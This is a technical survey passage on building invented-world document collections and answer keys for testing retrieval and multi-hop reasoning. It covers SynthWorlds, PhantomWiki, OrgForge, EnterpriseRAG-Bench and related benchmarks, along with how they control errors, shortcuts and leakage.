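A model that reads Anna's article, follows the chain to Cora and answers only "Dov Hale" has reasoned correctly but stopped too early. Its one answer is correct (P = 1), but it has found only half of the answers in the key (R = 1/2), so its F1 score is 2/3. A model that starts from Edith and never looks for a second birdwatcher finds nobody and scores zero.

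### Real relations under new names

SynthWorlds takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". Gu and colleagues started from the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages and added neighbouring entities in 11 rounds.

A few relations, such as "located in", dominate Wikidata, and a plain sample would contain little else. The program therefore chooses which relation to follow with the probability

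P(r) = |Γ(r)|^α / Σ |Γ(k)|^α

where |Γ(r)| is the number of candidate facts with relation r, the sum runs over all the relations k that the entity has, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an entity has 100 facts with one relation and a single fact with another. With α = 1, the program chooses the rare relation 1% of the time, and with α = 0 it does so half the time. Gu and colleagues used α = 0.4, which gives about 14%.

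They then discarded poorly connected entities until every remaining entity had at least 19 links to others in the sample, and kept the largest connected group.

A language model proposes a new name that suits the type of thing being renamed. The Nile River may become the Lora River but not the Lora Pavilion, since a reader should still know that it is a river. The new name also must not hint at the old one. "Torioka" would be a bad replacement for Tokyo because it still sounds Japanese.

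If one entity's name contains another's and a fact in the database connects the two, the program renames the entity with the shorter name first, then gives the new name to the language model when renaming the other. This is how the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Similarly, Vancouver becomes Metronis, and George Vancouver, the naval officer the city is named after, then becomes Altheon Metronis.

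Gu and colleagues moved all dates forward by 39 years, so parents are still older than their children and terms of office last as long as they did before. They left out heights, populations and other quantities because these would identify a place.

Some clues to the real subjects survive the renaming and the date shift. The shift changes only the year and leaves the day and month intact, so the renamed Mumbai leaves one state on 14 August 1986, 39 years after the last day of British rule in India. The program also renames only things whose names begin with a capital letter, so the element einsteinium would keep its name and reveal which scientist it honours. Gu and colleagues removed pages with this kind of leak. They also told GPT-5-mini that the names on each page had been changed, asked it to guess the real subject, and removed every page it got right. This check cost $188, about half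 the cost of building the whole collection, whereas the renaming cost six cents. The check is strict for GPT-5-mini, but a stronger model may recognise more subjects.

The paper gives the number of documents as 6,920 in the introduction, but as 6,290 in the table of statistics and the main description of the data. The other statistics support the smaller number. Pages have 14.6 links on average, and 0.23% of all possible links between pages exist. Dividing 14.6 by the number of other pages gives 0.23% if there are 6,290 pages, but 0.21% if there are 6,920.

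### Six question patterns

SynthWorlds builds its questions from patterns borrowed from MuSiQue, each connecting a few facts. The program searches the fact list for a set of facts that fits a pattern. GPT-5-mini then writes a simple question for each part and combines these into one. A check ensures that the starting names appear in the final question and the intermediate ones do not. Each of the 1,200 questions has one version with invented names and one with real names.

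| Pattern | Shape | Simple questions | Facts | Example with the real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chain | 2 | 2 | The year of a Hugo nomination for the screenwriter of a *Star Trek* episode |
| B | Chain | 3 | 3 | The home of the chairperson of a Thai princess's family |
| C | Two branches that meet | 3 | 4 | The organisation that employs Johann Bernoulli's student and has Alexander Todd's adviser as a member |
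| D | Chain | 4 | 4 | The date when the teacher of a Bulgarian ruler's mother moved to a certain city |
| E | Two branches that meet, then one more step | 4 | 5 | A war fought by a ruler whom the solver identifies by his country and his godparent |
| F | A longer and a shorter branch that meet | 4 | 5 | The student of Robert Bunsen who also directed the University of London |

In patterns C, E and F, the solver has to follow two branches and find the thing that satisfies both, which PhantomWiki's grammar never requires.

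Choosing the facts before writing the question protects the answer key from a language model's mistakes. *OCC-RAG* (2026), which uses the same approach on real text, explains that a model may write a valid question and then answer it wrongly. Taking the answer from the chosen path through the facts avoids this error because the model doesn't supply the answer.

This shows that the answer in the key is correct, but not that it is the only correct answer. If a film had two screenwriters, the paths through them might lead to different answers. Gu and colleagues keep at most one path for each starting point and sequence of relations. They describe this rule as a way to limit repetition, and it is unclear whether it also rejects questions that have other paths. A researcher inspected 30 questions and judged all of them correct and unambiguous, but with a sample of that size, up to about one in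 ten of all the questions could still be faulty.

The paper's six examples suggest that some faults remain. The question for pattern D uses real names but asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which appears to be an invented name that the program failed to change back. The question for pattern E describes the German emperor William I as someone whose godparent was Princess Margaret of Connaught. She was born in 1882, 85 years after him, so the language model has probably reversed the relation. A solver who took the question literally would find no such emperor. PhantomWiki's questions are clumsier, but they cannot contain this kind of error.

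### Navigation by links

SynthWorlds has a second task, which involves no questions. An agent (a language model that can take actions) starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links or going back. The shortest route is typically 5 clicks and never more than 11, and the agent may take at most 30 steps.

Gu and colleagues measure difficulty by the average number of clicks someone choosing links at random would need to reach the target page. This number, h, is 0 for the target page. For any other page, it is 1 plus the average h of the pages it links to. The length of the shortest route is a poor measure of difficulty because it ignores the wrong links along the way.

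Suppose the starting page has ten links. One leads to the target, and each of the other nine leads to a page whose only link goes back to the start. If h is the average number of clicks needed to reach the target by following links at random, then h = 1 + 0.9 × (1 + h), so h = 19, although the target is one click away. With ninety-nine such pages instead of nine, h would be 199.

The 1,000 pairs of pages are divided into five groups by expected clicks, from 50–1,000 up to 1–10 million. Each pair has the same grade in both versions because the links are the same whether the names are real or invented. The measure doesn't account for the link text. A model that has learned that Ghent is in Belgium can find a route to Brussels that a random clicker would need thousands of attempts to find, and the comparison between real and invented names depends on this advantage.

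### Random network or real structure

In PhantomWiki's random network, people have similar numbers of friends. If the average is three, it is very unlikely that anyone in a world of 5,000 people has as many as twenty. In Wikidata, most pages have a few links, but a small number of hubs, such as large countries, have a great many. Searches in real collections often reach a hub, where there are far more links to follow.

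Hubs would also make the same few entities appear in many questions, so Gu and colleagues use each fact and each intermediate entity at most five times per pattern.

The real structure also preserves regularities that help a careful guesser, such as university staff tending to have degrees. In PhantomWiki, a person's job is unrelated to their hobby or friends. This makes guessing useless, but it also removes a kind of reasoning that people rely on when they search. A random network is useful for finding which step of a chain went wrong, while a real structure is better for testing search in something like an encyclopedia.

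### What counts as a step

Gong and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of reasoning steps. The question about the birdwatcher has four: one for the hobby, one for the friend and two for the nephew, because a solver has to find a sibling first and then the sibling's son.

This measures how many steps the chain has, but not how many people each step can involve. To be sure of the complete answer in the six-person world, a solver needs the facts about all six people. A question about the friends of someone's friends' friends has only three steps, but if everyone has three friends, it can lead to as many as 27 people. Gong and colleagues also report results separately for questions with a single answer, which removes some of this effect.

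Long chains in small worlds can return to an entity already in the chain. For example, if Anna's only friend is Bram and his only friend is Anna, then the friend of the friend of Anna is Anna. Gu and colleagues avoid this by requiring all the entities in a question to be different.

Step counts from different tests are not comparable. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) uses PhantomWiki worlds of 25 people and reports difficulties from 1 to 9. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which uses the same generator to train search agents, has chains of up to seven relations, but the single relation "second cousin" can take five steps. Gu and colleagues count simple questions as steps, so pattern C has three steps even though it depends on four facts.

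The count also describes the route the tester intended, but a solver may find a shorter one. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) therefore compares the number of steps in a model's written reasoning with the intended number and puts correct answers with fewer steps in a separate category.

### Shared names, several answers and no answer

PhantomWiki can give two people the same name, but Gong and colleagues used unique names in their experiments. With unique names, "the friend of David" has one meaning, and an agent can open David's article by its title. Shared names would test whether a model can tell two Davids apart, as it often must in real documents, but the tester would have to add a detail that identifies the right David or accept the friends of both. Keeping names unique requires a check, because even if the generator drew evenly from its roughly 15 million full names, a world of 5,000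 people would contain about one pair with the same name.

Builders disagree about whether a question may have several correct answers. *Dr. Free* (2026), which has a language model write training questions for search agents, requires every step to have only one possible result and abandons the question otherwise. This makes marking simple and lets a solver stop at the first answer it finds. PhantomWiki accepts any number of answers and tells the model to list them all, so it also tests whether the model searches thoroughly, which matters in tasks such as finding every contract with a certain clause. However, a low score may then reflect either faulty reasoning or an incomplete search.

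A question made by filling a template at random often has no answer. Cora has no friends, for example, so nobody is the nephew of her friend. The package's standard command includes a "valid-only" option, which presumably drops such questions. Keeping some of them would show whether a model answers that nobody fits or makes up a name. The correct answer is certain in an invented world, because an empty result from Prolog means that no such person exists, whereas a missing answer in real documents might only mean that nobody wrote the fact down.

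Questions with an empty answer key need an extra scoring rule. Recall divides by the number of correct answers, which is zero for these questions, so the tester has to decide in advance that an empty answer earns full marks and any name earns none.

### How a rare attribute creates a shortcut

Suppose a tester tries to make the question about the six-person world harder by making it more specific: "Which nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching is a pilot?" The intended route now has five steps and leads to Finn. But Finn is the only pilot in this world, so a solver who searches for "pilot" finds him at once and can ignore the birdwatchers, the friends and the nephews.

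The same thing can happen in the patterns where two branches meet. If only one person in the collection ever directed the University of London, the branch about Robert Bunsen adds nothing to pattern F.

PhantomWiki's grammar never puts a condition on the answer, so it avoids this form of the problem. But its questions can start from an attribute, and the number of people who share that attribute depends on the size of the world. With 600 hobbies and 50 people, a given birdwatcher has a 92% chance of being the only one, so a search for "birdwatching" usually leads straight to the right article. In a world of 5,000 people there are about eight birdwatchers, and a solver has to follow the chain from each of them. The second question requires much more work, even though the wording and number of steps are the same. When scores fall as the world grows, some of the drop may come from these extra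 branches rather than from trouble finding documents. A tester can separate the two effects by comparing questions that start from an attribute with questions that start from a unique name, since the grammar produces both.

Other builders guard against shortcuts in real data. *HiddenPathQA* (2026), a test built on Wikidata, rejects a question if a single fact connects its start to its answer. Its example is a question about which disease thalidomide can help with. The intended path runs through a protein and a gene to multiple myeloma, but Wikidata also lists the disease directly as one that the drug treats. *Iris* (2026) replaces every searchable name in a question with a description that fits only one thing. This helps only if the words of the description do not appear on the page, as "birdwatching" does in PhantomWiki. *Omanic* (2026) checks that a solver must complete every step to reach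 the answer.

With a complete fact list, a program can do much of this last check. It removes one condition from the query and runs the query again. If the answer set stays the same, a solver could have skipped that condition. In the six-person world, `job(Y, "pilot")` returns Finn on its own, so the program would reject the question before any model was tested on it.

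## Turning facts into documents that agree with one another

A model under test receives only the documents, not the fact list or the logic program behind the answer key. If the documents disagree with the facts, correct reasoning can still lead to an answer that counts as wrong. In the six-person world, Cora Hale's sons are Dov and Finn. If her article leaves out Finn, a reader who follows the birdwatching question correctly will miss half of the answer unless they happen to open Finn's article.

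The simplest way to write the documents is to have a program fill in stock sentences with the facts. A language model can also turn the facts into prose, which reads better but may contain mistakes. Some builders run a simulation to determine what happens and use a language model only for the wording.

### Stock sentences

PhantomWiki fills in templates to produce sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching". The program can misstate a fact only if the template is wrong, and that mistake would appear in every article and be easy to notice. The program also writes articles for 10,000 people in about six seconds.

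Gong and colleagues also tried having Llama-3.3-70B write the articles. They found factual errors, and guaranteeing correct text would have required extra spending and outside checks, so they kept the templates. They don't report an error rate, and newer models may well do better.

The drawback of templates is that every article has the same sentences in the same order, so a model that has learned to read one can read them all. A tester could write ten templates for each fact and pick one at random, which would vary the wording without putting the facts at risk. But the articles would still lack much of what makes real text hard to read, such as references to Finn as "her younger son" in one paragraph and by name in another.

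### A language model writes from the fact list

For SynthWorlds, GPT-5-mini used a list of facts about each entity to write a page about it. Gu and colleagues instructed it to mention every fact, add no others, and use no proper nouns except those on the list. They had it write the version with invented names first. A model writing about Austria might add facts about Vienna from its training data, which contains nothing about an invented country.

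In early trials, the model received every fact that involved the entity, whether as subject or object, and sometimes reversed a relation. For example, a page might describe a person as both the son and the father of someone else. The researchers therefore gave the model only the facts in which the entity was the subject, or only those in which it was the object, whichever set was larger. The remaining facts can still appear on other pages, as they often do in a real encyclopedia.

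Next, the model marked each mention of an entity with an identifier, called a symbolic reference:

```
Derek Veylan {e1} was born in Metronis {e2}.
```

The identifiers become the links between pages. They also let the model produce a second version of each page with real names, by replacing `e1` with Ryan Reynolds and `e2` with Vancouver. The two versions have nearly the same sentences in the same order, so differences in writing are unlikely to explain a difference in scores. Writing both versions cost $176, or about three cents per pair of pages.

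The prose still shows signs of having been written from a list of facts. The page on the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg reads like an ordinary encyclopedia entry until its last sentence, which states that he "is described by Obálky knih", a Czech database of book covers. A human editor would have left that out, but the model was required to include every fact on the list.

Two researchers compared 28 of the pages with their fact lists, 798 facts in all. They found no contradictions, and 98.8% of the facts were present. If the true contradiction rate were 0.4%, a sample this large would contain no contradictions only about 4% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. Because some facts were missing, another model pass identified which facts each page contained, and the program built questions only from those.

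This comparison covered only the facts on the lists, not statements the model might have added. A program rejected any page that mentioned an entity not on its list, but an added sentence such as "She never married" contains no name and could have passed.

### Why small error rates matter

Suppose the writer misstates each fact with probability *e*, independently of the others. A question that needs *k* facts works only if all of them are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. The chance that the documents no longer support the answer key is therefore

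1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

| Error rate per fact | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 14.1% | 26.3% |

Even a 3% error rate in the documents' facts would break about a quarter of the ten-step questions. A flawless model would score 97% on one-step questions but 74% on ten-step questions, and a tester might conclude that it struggles with long chains of reasoning.

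Errors in the documents are more likely to affect a question with several answers than its number of steps suggests. "Who are the friends of David's friends?" takes two steps, but if everyone has three friends, the complete answer depends on twelve list entries, three in David's article and three in each of his friends' articles. If 1% of entries are wrong, at least one of those twelve is wrong in 11% of cases, compared with 2% for a two-step question that needs only two facts.

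Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that confuses "student" with "student of" will make the same mistake on many pages, so most of the broken questions will be about teachers. The overall share of broken questions may then be lower than the formula predicts, but scores on one type of question could be worthless. If a fact appears in two articles and only one gets it right, the corpus contains an unplanned contradiction, and the model being tested has to guess which article is right.

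### A simulation keeps the record

A company's documents are harder to keep consistent than a set of biographies, because one event may appear in a chat, a support ticket, a report and an invoice. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) divides the work between an ordinary program and language models. The program simulates a company day by day and records each event, such as who is on call, which system has failed and which customers depend on it. Language models propose what each department might do that day and write the documents, but they cannot change the record. The program checks every proposal first and rejects, for example, one that names a person who doesn't exist or one for a team celebration while the company's systems are in serious trouble.

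Flynt illustrates this with the question "Why does the Acme Corp invoice include a $200 SLA credit?" (An SLA, or service-level agreement, is a promise about how reliably a service will run.) A database fails on the morning of day 8 and stays down for 62.3 hours, until late on day 10. Acme's contract entitles it to a credit of 2% of its monthly fee for each calendar day of the outage after the first. Acme pays $5,000 a month, so the credit is $5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200. The invoice contains the amount, an engineering report gives the cause, and an email from Acme shows that the failure affected the company. A model has to find and combine these documents, while the tester can read the whole explanation from the record.

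The record also lets testers ask about things that did not happen. Simulated customers write to support only when they have a reason, such as the failure of a system they use. The tester can be sure which affected customers never did, because the record would show any contact.

In a 60-day run, a company of 41 employees produced 4,788 documents, about two-thirds of them chat threads. A second run with the same seed would have the same system failures and departures but different conversations, because the language models would word things differently and might propose different activities. Flynt therefore recommends asking only about events that the program alone determines.

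To measure consistency, Flynt compared OrgForge's documents about ten incidents with documents produced by two simpler methods. In both, a language model wrote five documents from a short brief, either separately or one after another with the earlier documents in view. A score from 0 to 1 combined three measures of how well the text matched the facts: names (35%), meaning (45%) and numbers (20%). OrgForge's documents scored 0.996, the separate ones 0.53 and the sequential ones 0.54.

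When the model was shown the earlier documents, the later ones agreed with them much more often, and agreement on names rose from 0.65 to 0.85. But their match with the brief barely improved. If the model invented a cause for the failure in the first document, it repeated that cause in the rest. A tester who only compares the documents with each other would therefore miss the error.

The gap between 0.996 and 0.54 probably exaggerates OrgForge's advantage. Flynt scored OrgForge's documents against the event record but the others against the brief, and OrgForge had about twenty documents per incident while the others had five. Numbers also counted as correct if they were within 15% of the true value, so a report that the database was down for 70 hours would have passed.

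The design also allows the prose to contradict the record. When a simulated engineer reviews a colleague's code, the language model writes a comment and separately fills in a field with its verdict, and the program uses only the field. If the comment is full of praise but the verdict is to request changes, the program records a request for changes. The record stays consistent, but a model that reads the comment has good reason to think the engineer approved the code. Flynt describes internal consistency as "an architectural guarantee", but this is true only of the record.

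### Checking the text against the facts

Simple programs can check names, dates and links exactly and with very little computation. In SynthWorlds, for instance, they confirm that both versions of a page link to the same entities and that no invented name remains in the real-named version. They cannot check whether the sentence around the names is true, since "Bram is the mother of Edith" contains the same names as "Edith is the mother of Bram".

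Another SynthWorlds check compares the page before and after the model adds the identifiers, and rejects it unless the two versions are more than 95% similar. This can miss a changed fact, because a page of 1,000 characters can pass with nearly 50 of them changed, and turning "mother" into "father" changes only two. The check also can't find a mistake that was already in the first draft.

A more thorough method is to have a language model list the facts in each document, so that a program can compare them. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) tested this on short collections of articles about real science, history and geography. The model recovered 34 of 40 selected facts, but only 5 of the 9 about history.

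To find a contradiction between two documents, the program must also match extracted facts that are about the same thing. This was possible for 24 of 27 selected facts. Together, the two rates suggest that the method would catch about 76% of contradictions (34/40 × 24/27), though the samples are small. The real figure may be lower, because a person judged these matches and accepted "exact value" and "precise value" as the same property. The program ignored only differences in capital letters and accents, so it would have treated them as different properties.

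The method can also report false conflicts. If Bram has two friends and two articles each mention a different one, the program finds two values for "friend of Bram" and reports a conflict. The builder of an invented world can avoid this by comparing the extracted facts with the original list, which includes both friends. This comparison also catches errors that every document repeats.

Language models can also judge whether a passage supports a fact. They handle paraphrase well, but a judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the passage, especially if one model does both jobs, as GPT-5-mini did in SynthWorlds. A majority vote among several judges reduces random mistakes but not shared ones, so the human check of 798 facts is valuable despite its small size.

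Testers can also measure how well a check works by planting errors. If the check finds 75% of the planted errors and 30 unplanted ones, there were probably about 40 unplanted errors in total, of which about 10 remain. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the unplanted ones.

### A company with half a million documents

The largest of these invented companies is Redwood Inference, a technology firm that Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) created in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* to test search in company files. Its 511,962 documents come from nine kinds of workplace system. Chat threads make up more than half (285,605) and emails almost a quarter (121,390). The rest are project tickets, shared files, sales records, meeting transcripts, code changes, support tickets and wiki pages.

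At this size, showing the model every related document each time it writes a new one would cost too much. The researchers first worked with a language model on a description of the company, its main initiatives, a staff directory and a folder structure. They then generated the documents in two ways. For a carefully connected core, they planned projects of about 100 documents each, gave the model the plan for the whole project and let it open the documents it had already written. For most of the collection, they gave the model only general information about the company and the file names of other documents on the same topic.

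When the researchers asked for 100 documents and supplied only the company description, more than 40% of the results nearly duplicated another document. To reduce this repetition, they divided each source into topics and subtopics, with at most 500 documents in each. The bulk documents are still less consistent than the core documents, and many mention employees who are not in the staff directory. Questions about people and questions that require several documents come only from the core.

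To make the collection messier, the researchers moved 8% of the documents to the wrong folders. They also added near-copies in which some facts differ, such as a chat message with newer information than a sales record.

#### Answers that may change

A language model wrote most of the 500 questions, along with their answers, after reading one or more documents. None of the questions come from a logic program. Another of the half-million documents might answer the same question, perhaps better or differently, and nobody can read them all to check.

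The researchers ran three search systems on each question, and three model judges decided whether any of the documents the systems found belonged in the answer key. The researchers dropped any question whose key needed correcting. This improves the key but can't ensure that it is complete, because a relevant document missing from the key would go unnoticed if all three systems failed to find it.

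Sun and colleagues therefore call their answer keys "revisable hypotheses". They collect corrections from people who use the test and plan to include them in later versions. Until then, they score all systems against the original key so that scores within one version stay comparable.

PhantomWiki's answer keys are complete, but it has no documents as varied as a sales record or a meeting transcript.

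#### What the first tests found

GPT-5.4 answered the questions using documents from each of three search methods and also judged the answers. It got 68.8% right with keyword search, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, and 51.4% with vector search, which compares numerical representations of meaning. An agent that searched the folders with command-line tools got 60.6% right. The agent's answers were the most complete, containing 61.1% of the required facts compared with 56.0% for keyword search. However, it could take up to ten minutes to answer a question.

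The weak result for vector search is surprising because the test includes 125 questions written to avoid the documents' wording, which should favour a method based on meaning. Vector search led to correct answers on 32.8% of these, compared with 44.8% for keyword search. The researchers suggest that the model behind the vector search had seen too little company jargon. Another possible explanation is that text by a single language model is unusually uniform, which makes documents harder for vector search to tell apart. Documents on different topics had an average similarity of 0.50 in the invented company and 0.36 in a sample from the researchers' own firm.

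The researchers also tested both kinds of search on collections of 5,000, 16,000, 50,000, 160,000 and all 511,962 documents. As the collection grew, each document's nearest neighbours became more similar to it, and both methods returned fewer of the needed documents in their top ten results. A score from a small sample of a company's files may therefore overstate how well a search system will do on all of them.

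#### What still looks artificial

The paper includes a frank list of features that set the collection apart from real company files:

- Values that should be random follow patterns, such as the timestamp 123456789 and customers with names like "ACME".
- Conversations stay on the subject, with few of the misunderstandings and interruptions of real chats. They are also longer than most real ones, at about 3,400 characters on average.
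- Some documents ignore the required layout or sit in folders where they make no sense, beyond the 8% that the researchers moved on purpose.
- Every document is plain text in a simple list of fields, so there are no nested email replies, embedded tables or images.
- Everything describes one technology company at one stage of its growth.

Some of these differences could help a search system for the wrong reasons. For example, if only the invented records contain round timestamps, a system could learn to use them as a clue. Other differences make searching easier in one way and harder in another. Less small talk means less irrelevant text to sort through, but the remaining documents resemble each other more closely.

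### Fixing the answers before writing the emails

*WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to keep the answers correct. A language model expands a short account of a project, such as a company newsletter, into a staff of 20 to 25 people, large pieces of work, smaller tasks and finally a diary for each task and day. The diary records what each person did, which problems came up and who solved them. The model writes the questions and answers from these diaries before it writes the emails.

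The answers are thus fixed before any emails are written, and the emails may add only details that don't change them. Taking an answer from the plan is easier than searching finished emails for it, because the model needs to read only the relevant part of the plan. The emails may still lack enough evidence for an answer, so a separate step links each answer to sentences in them.

Many of the errors concerned time. Sutradhar and colleagues use the term "future leak" for a description of a piece of work that mentions something that has not happened yet. After each stage, programs and language models check the text for such mistakes and send it back for revision. The researchers report that even the best models kept making errors despite repeated changes to the instructions.

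The four resulting collections are small, with 127 to 181 emails and 22 to 28 questions each. Each covers a team of more than 20 people over about 100 days or longer, which comes to only one or two emails a day for the whole team. The researchers did not measure how similar the emails are to those of a real company, which they name as a limitation. Every question also has an answer, so the test cannot measure whether a system reports that it found nothing.

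Two of the four projects start from real public documents: a post on the payment company Stripe's engineering blog and the release notes for the code editor VS Code. The employees and their emails are invented, but a model might already know the products, which weakens the main advantage of an invented world. A closed-book test would show how much this matters.

Neither of the two agents tested did very well. On a weighted score from 0 to 1, they averaged between 0.69 and 0.79 on the four collections. GPT-5.4 was the model behind both agents and also graded their answers. The better agent included about two-thirds of the required information in short answers but only half in longer ones, such as project status reports.

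### What an agent can see at a given moment

A correct answer can become wrong an hour later. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) gives the example of a payment service that fails one evening. An engineer named Rohan handles the problem, and Priya, a product manager, gets news only by email.

| Time | What Rohan can see | What Priya can see |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | An open incident that nobody has acknowledged | Nothing |
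| 19:05 | An acknowledged incident and a note about a recent settings change | Nothing |
| 20:30 | The same incident and a proposed fix | Nothing |
| 21:05 | A resolved incident with its cause and the completed fix | A summary email |

At 19:05, Rohan asks an agent for the status of the incident. The right answer is that he has acknowledged it, nobody knows the cause, and there is no fix yet. But most tests use a single copy of the company's data from the end of the story. An agent that reads this copy will report that the incident is over, and a tester who takes the answer key from the same copy will mark that answer correct.

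Deleting every record created after 19:05 does not solve the problem. The incident record was created at 18:42, but its final version includes seven later log entries, the cause of the incident and the time it was resolved. Its description might also mention the fix.

Sahu and Arora reconstruct each record in two steps. First, fixed rules remove entries with later dates and clear any values that depend on them, such as the duration of an incident that is still open. Then a language model handles what the rules cannot, such as working out the status at that time or rewriting a description that mentions later events. If ρ(*a*, *t*) is record *a* as it stood at time *t*, the world that person *P* can see is

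W(*P*, *t*) = { ρ(*a*, *t*) : *a* existed by time *t* and *P* may see *a* }

The data can change only at a limited number of moments, so the system reconstructs the records for all of them before the test and saves the differences. No language model reconstructs records during the test, and every agent gets identical data.

The rewriting is the weak point because a model might leave a hint about the future in a description or remove something that people already knew. Sahu and Arora consider checking for these errors an open problem, and they report no scores for any agent.

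A simulation can avoid some of the rewriting by saving each message when it occurs. OrgForge also gives every employee a separate clock. When several people take part in an event, the program first sets their clocks to the latest time among them, so nobody replies to a message before it arrives. The tester can then ask, for example, whether a certain employee could have known by 14:00 on day 14 that a deal was at risk.

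The agent's own actions also change the world. In *EmailBench* (2026), by Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, agents work with an invented mailbox of 65 messages and can move, send or delete messages. The system logs these actions, but an agent that reads its messages again gets the original mailbox. If it moves an email and then checks the result, it may conclude that the move failed.

### Planting contradictions on purpose

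Real collections contain outdated and conflicting documents, so testers sometimes add errors deliberately. They know where each error is, so they can measure its effect.

*RAGStress* (2026) compares how several kinds of damage affect five retrieval systems answering multiple-choice questions. Contradictory documents lowered accuracy by 10.5 to 66.9 percentage points, depending on the system. The worst-affected system fell to 31.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Documents that merely looked relevant and typing errors in numbers did much less harm, lowering accuracy by about 10 points at most. Testing with only typing errors may therefore overstate how well a system copes with bad documents.

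González and Díaz varied contradictions and poor structure separately. They began with five articles on real subjects and asked the same 25 questions about four collections:

- the five original articles
- the originals and five copies with changed facts, such as a speed of light of 250,000 km/s
- five damaged versions of the originals, with missing text, repeated paragraphs or broken references, but no changed facts
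- all of these articles together, plus five copies with both changed facts and structural damage

A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it agreed with the retrieved text. The average was 0.98 for the originals, 0.88 with the contradictory copies, 0.93 for the damaged articles and 0.92 for the full mixture. In several cases, the answer was correct but the retrieved text also contained a false value. Marking only the answer would not reveal that false value.

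The comparison does not isolate the effect of contradictions, because the second collection also has twice as many articles as the first, and each changed article closely resembles an original. The lower rating could be partly due to these near-copies crowding other documents out of the search results. EnterpriseRAG-Bench has the same problem, because its near-copies also contain changed facts.

A generator could separate the effects of near-copies and contradictions by producing four collections of equal size: one with neither, one with reworded copies that keep the same facts, one with contradictions between documents that otherwise have little in common, and one with reworded copies whose facts have been changed. If scores fell as much with the consistent copies as with the contradictory ones, the contradictions would not be the cause.

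Using real subjects caused a further problem for González and Díaz, because when documents disagree about the speed of light, a model can pick the right value from memory. It can't do this when two documents disagree about the job of an invented person such as Cora Hale, and the documents may not show which is correct. The tester then has to give the model a reason to prefer one, such as a later date, or accept an answer that reports the disagreement.

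## Running the test and reading the scores

A model can score very differently on the same corpus depending on how it gets the documents. On a set of questions about renamed people and places, GPT-5-mini scored 0 F1 with no documents, 24 after a single search, and 90 when the prompt contained the documents it needed. A tester needs to run the same questions under several conditions to see where a model loses points.

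### Which conditions to run

| Condition | What the model gets | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Only the question | Guessing and leaked answers |
| Needed documents supplied | The few documents that contain the answer, plus distractors | Reading and reasoning |
| Whole corpus in the prompt | Every document | Reading and reasoning, plus finding passages in a long text |
| One-step RAG | The results of one search | Reading and reasoning, plus how much one search can find |
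| Agentic search | Tools to search and open documents | Reading and reasoning, plus planning and running a search |

The closed-book score on an invented world should be close to zero. Gu and colleagues got scores between 0.2 and 1.8 F1 from four models on the renamed half of SynthWorlds. A clearly higher score means that answers have leaked or are easy to guess. PhantomWiki's answers may be easy to guess, because about a third of its questions begin with "How many". If the right answer to 30% of these questions were 1, a model that always answered "1" would score about 10 points overall. The main PhantomWiki experiments do not include a closed-book condition to measure this effect. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, a later study that uses PhantomWiki, leaves out these questions so that counting does not affect the results.

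Giving a model the documents it needs removes the search step. Gu and colleagues gave each model ten documents, of which two to four were necessary and the rest were distractors. The model's score on this test is a rough upper limit on what it could score with a better search system. The test can also expose faulty questions, since a question that several strong models get wrong even with the evidence supplied is worth rechecking. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a similar check. Its invented facts first appear in a text of only about 2,000 tokens, where every leading model tested answered at least 98 of 100 questions correctly, so the wording of the questions is unlikely to explain a lower score on a longer text.

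A test of an agent needs a closed environment. In *MExAS* (2026), a test of searches that must find every relevant item, each agent works in a sandbox with no internet access, and its folder contains only the documents and the task. This matters even more for a generated world. PhantomWiki, for example, is a public package, so an agent with internet access that found the random seed could rebuild the world and its answer key.

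Test settings also affect the score. Gong and colleagues allowed an agent up to 50 steps, gave one-step RAG four documents, and stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. *PhantomEnvironments* reports that a better search model and a more generous setup raised the scores of every model it tested. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless these settings match.

### What PhantomWiki showed in early 2025

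Gong and colleagues tested four models on worlds of 50, 500 and 5,000 people, with 500 questions per world. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. These are the F1 scores for two of the models:

| Condition | GPT-4o, 50 people | GPT-4o, 500 | GPT-4o, 5,000 | Llama-3.3-70B, 50 people | Llama, 500 | Llama, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
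| Whole corpus, no worked examples | 27.2 | 16.8 | too long | 25.6 | 11.6 | too long |
| Whole corpus, step by step | 50.7 | 41.0 | too long | 48.4 | 26.0 | too long |
| One-step RAG, no worked examples | 20.5 | 13.6 | 10.1 | 17.6 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| One-step RAG, step by step | 14.1 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Agentic search | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 30.9 |

In the step-by-step conditions, the prompt included worked examples of the reasoning, which nearly doubled both models' scores in the smallest world when the whole corpus was also in the prompt. As the world grew to 500 people, GPT-4o's score fell from 50.7 to 41.0 and Llama's fell by almost half, although every article was still in the prompt. Gong and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to find the right articles in a long text. The scores may also have fallen partly because answering a question that starts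 from a hobby requires following up more people in a larger world.

One-step RAG scored near zero on questions that needed five or more reasoning steps, even in the world of 50 people. Models with the whole corpus in the prompt fell to near zero only at about 15 steps. One-step RAG fails on these questions because it searches only once, before the model knows the intermediate names, and not because of the collection's size.

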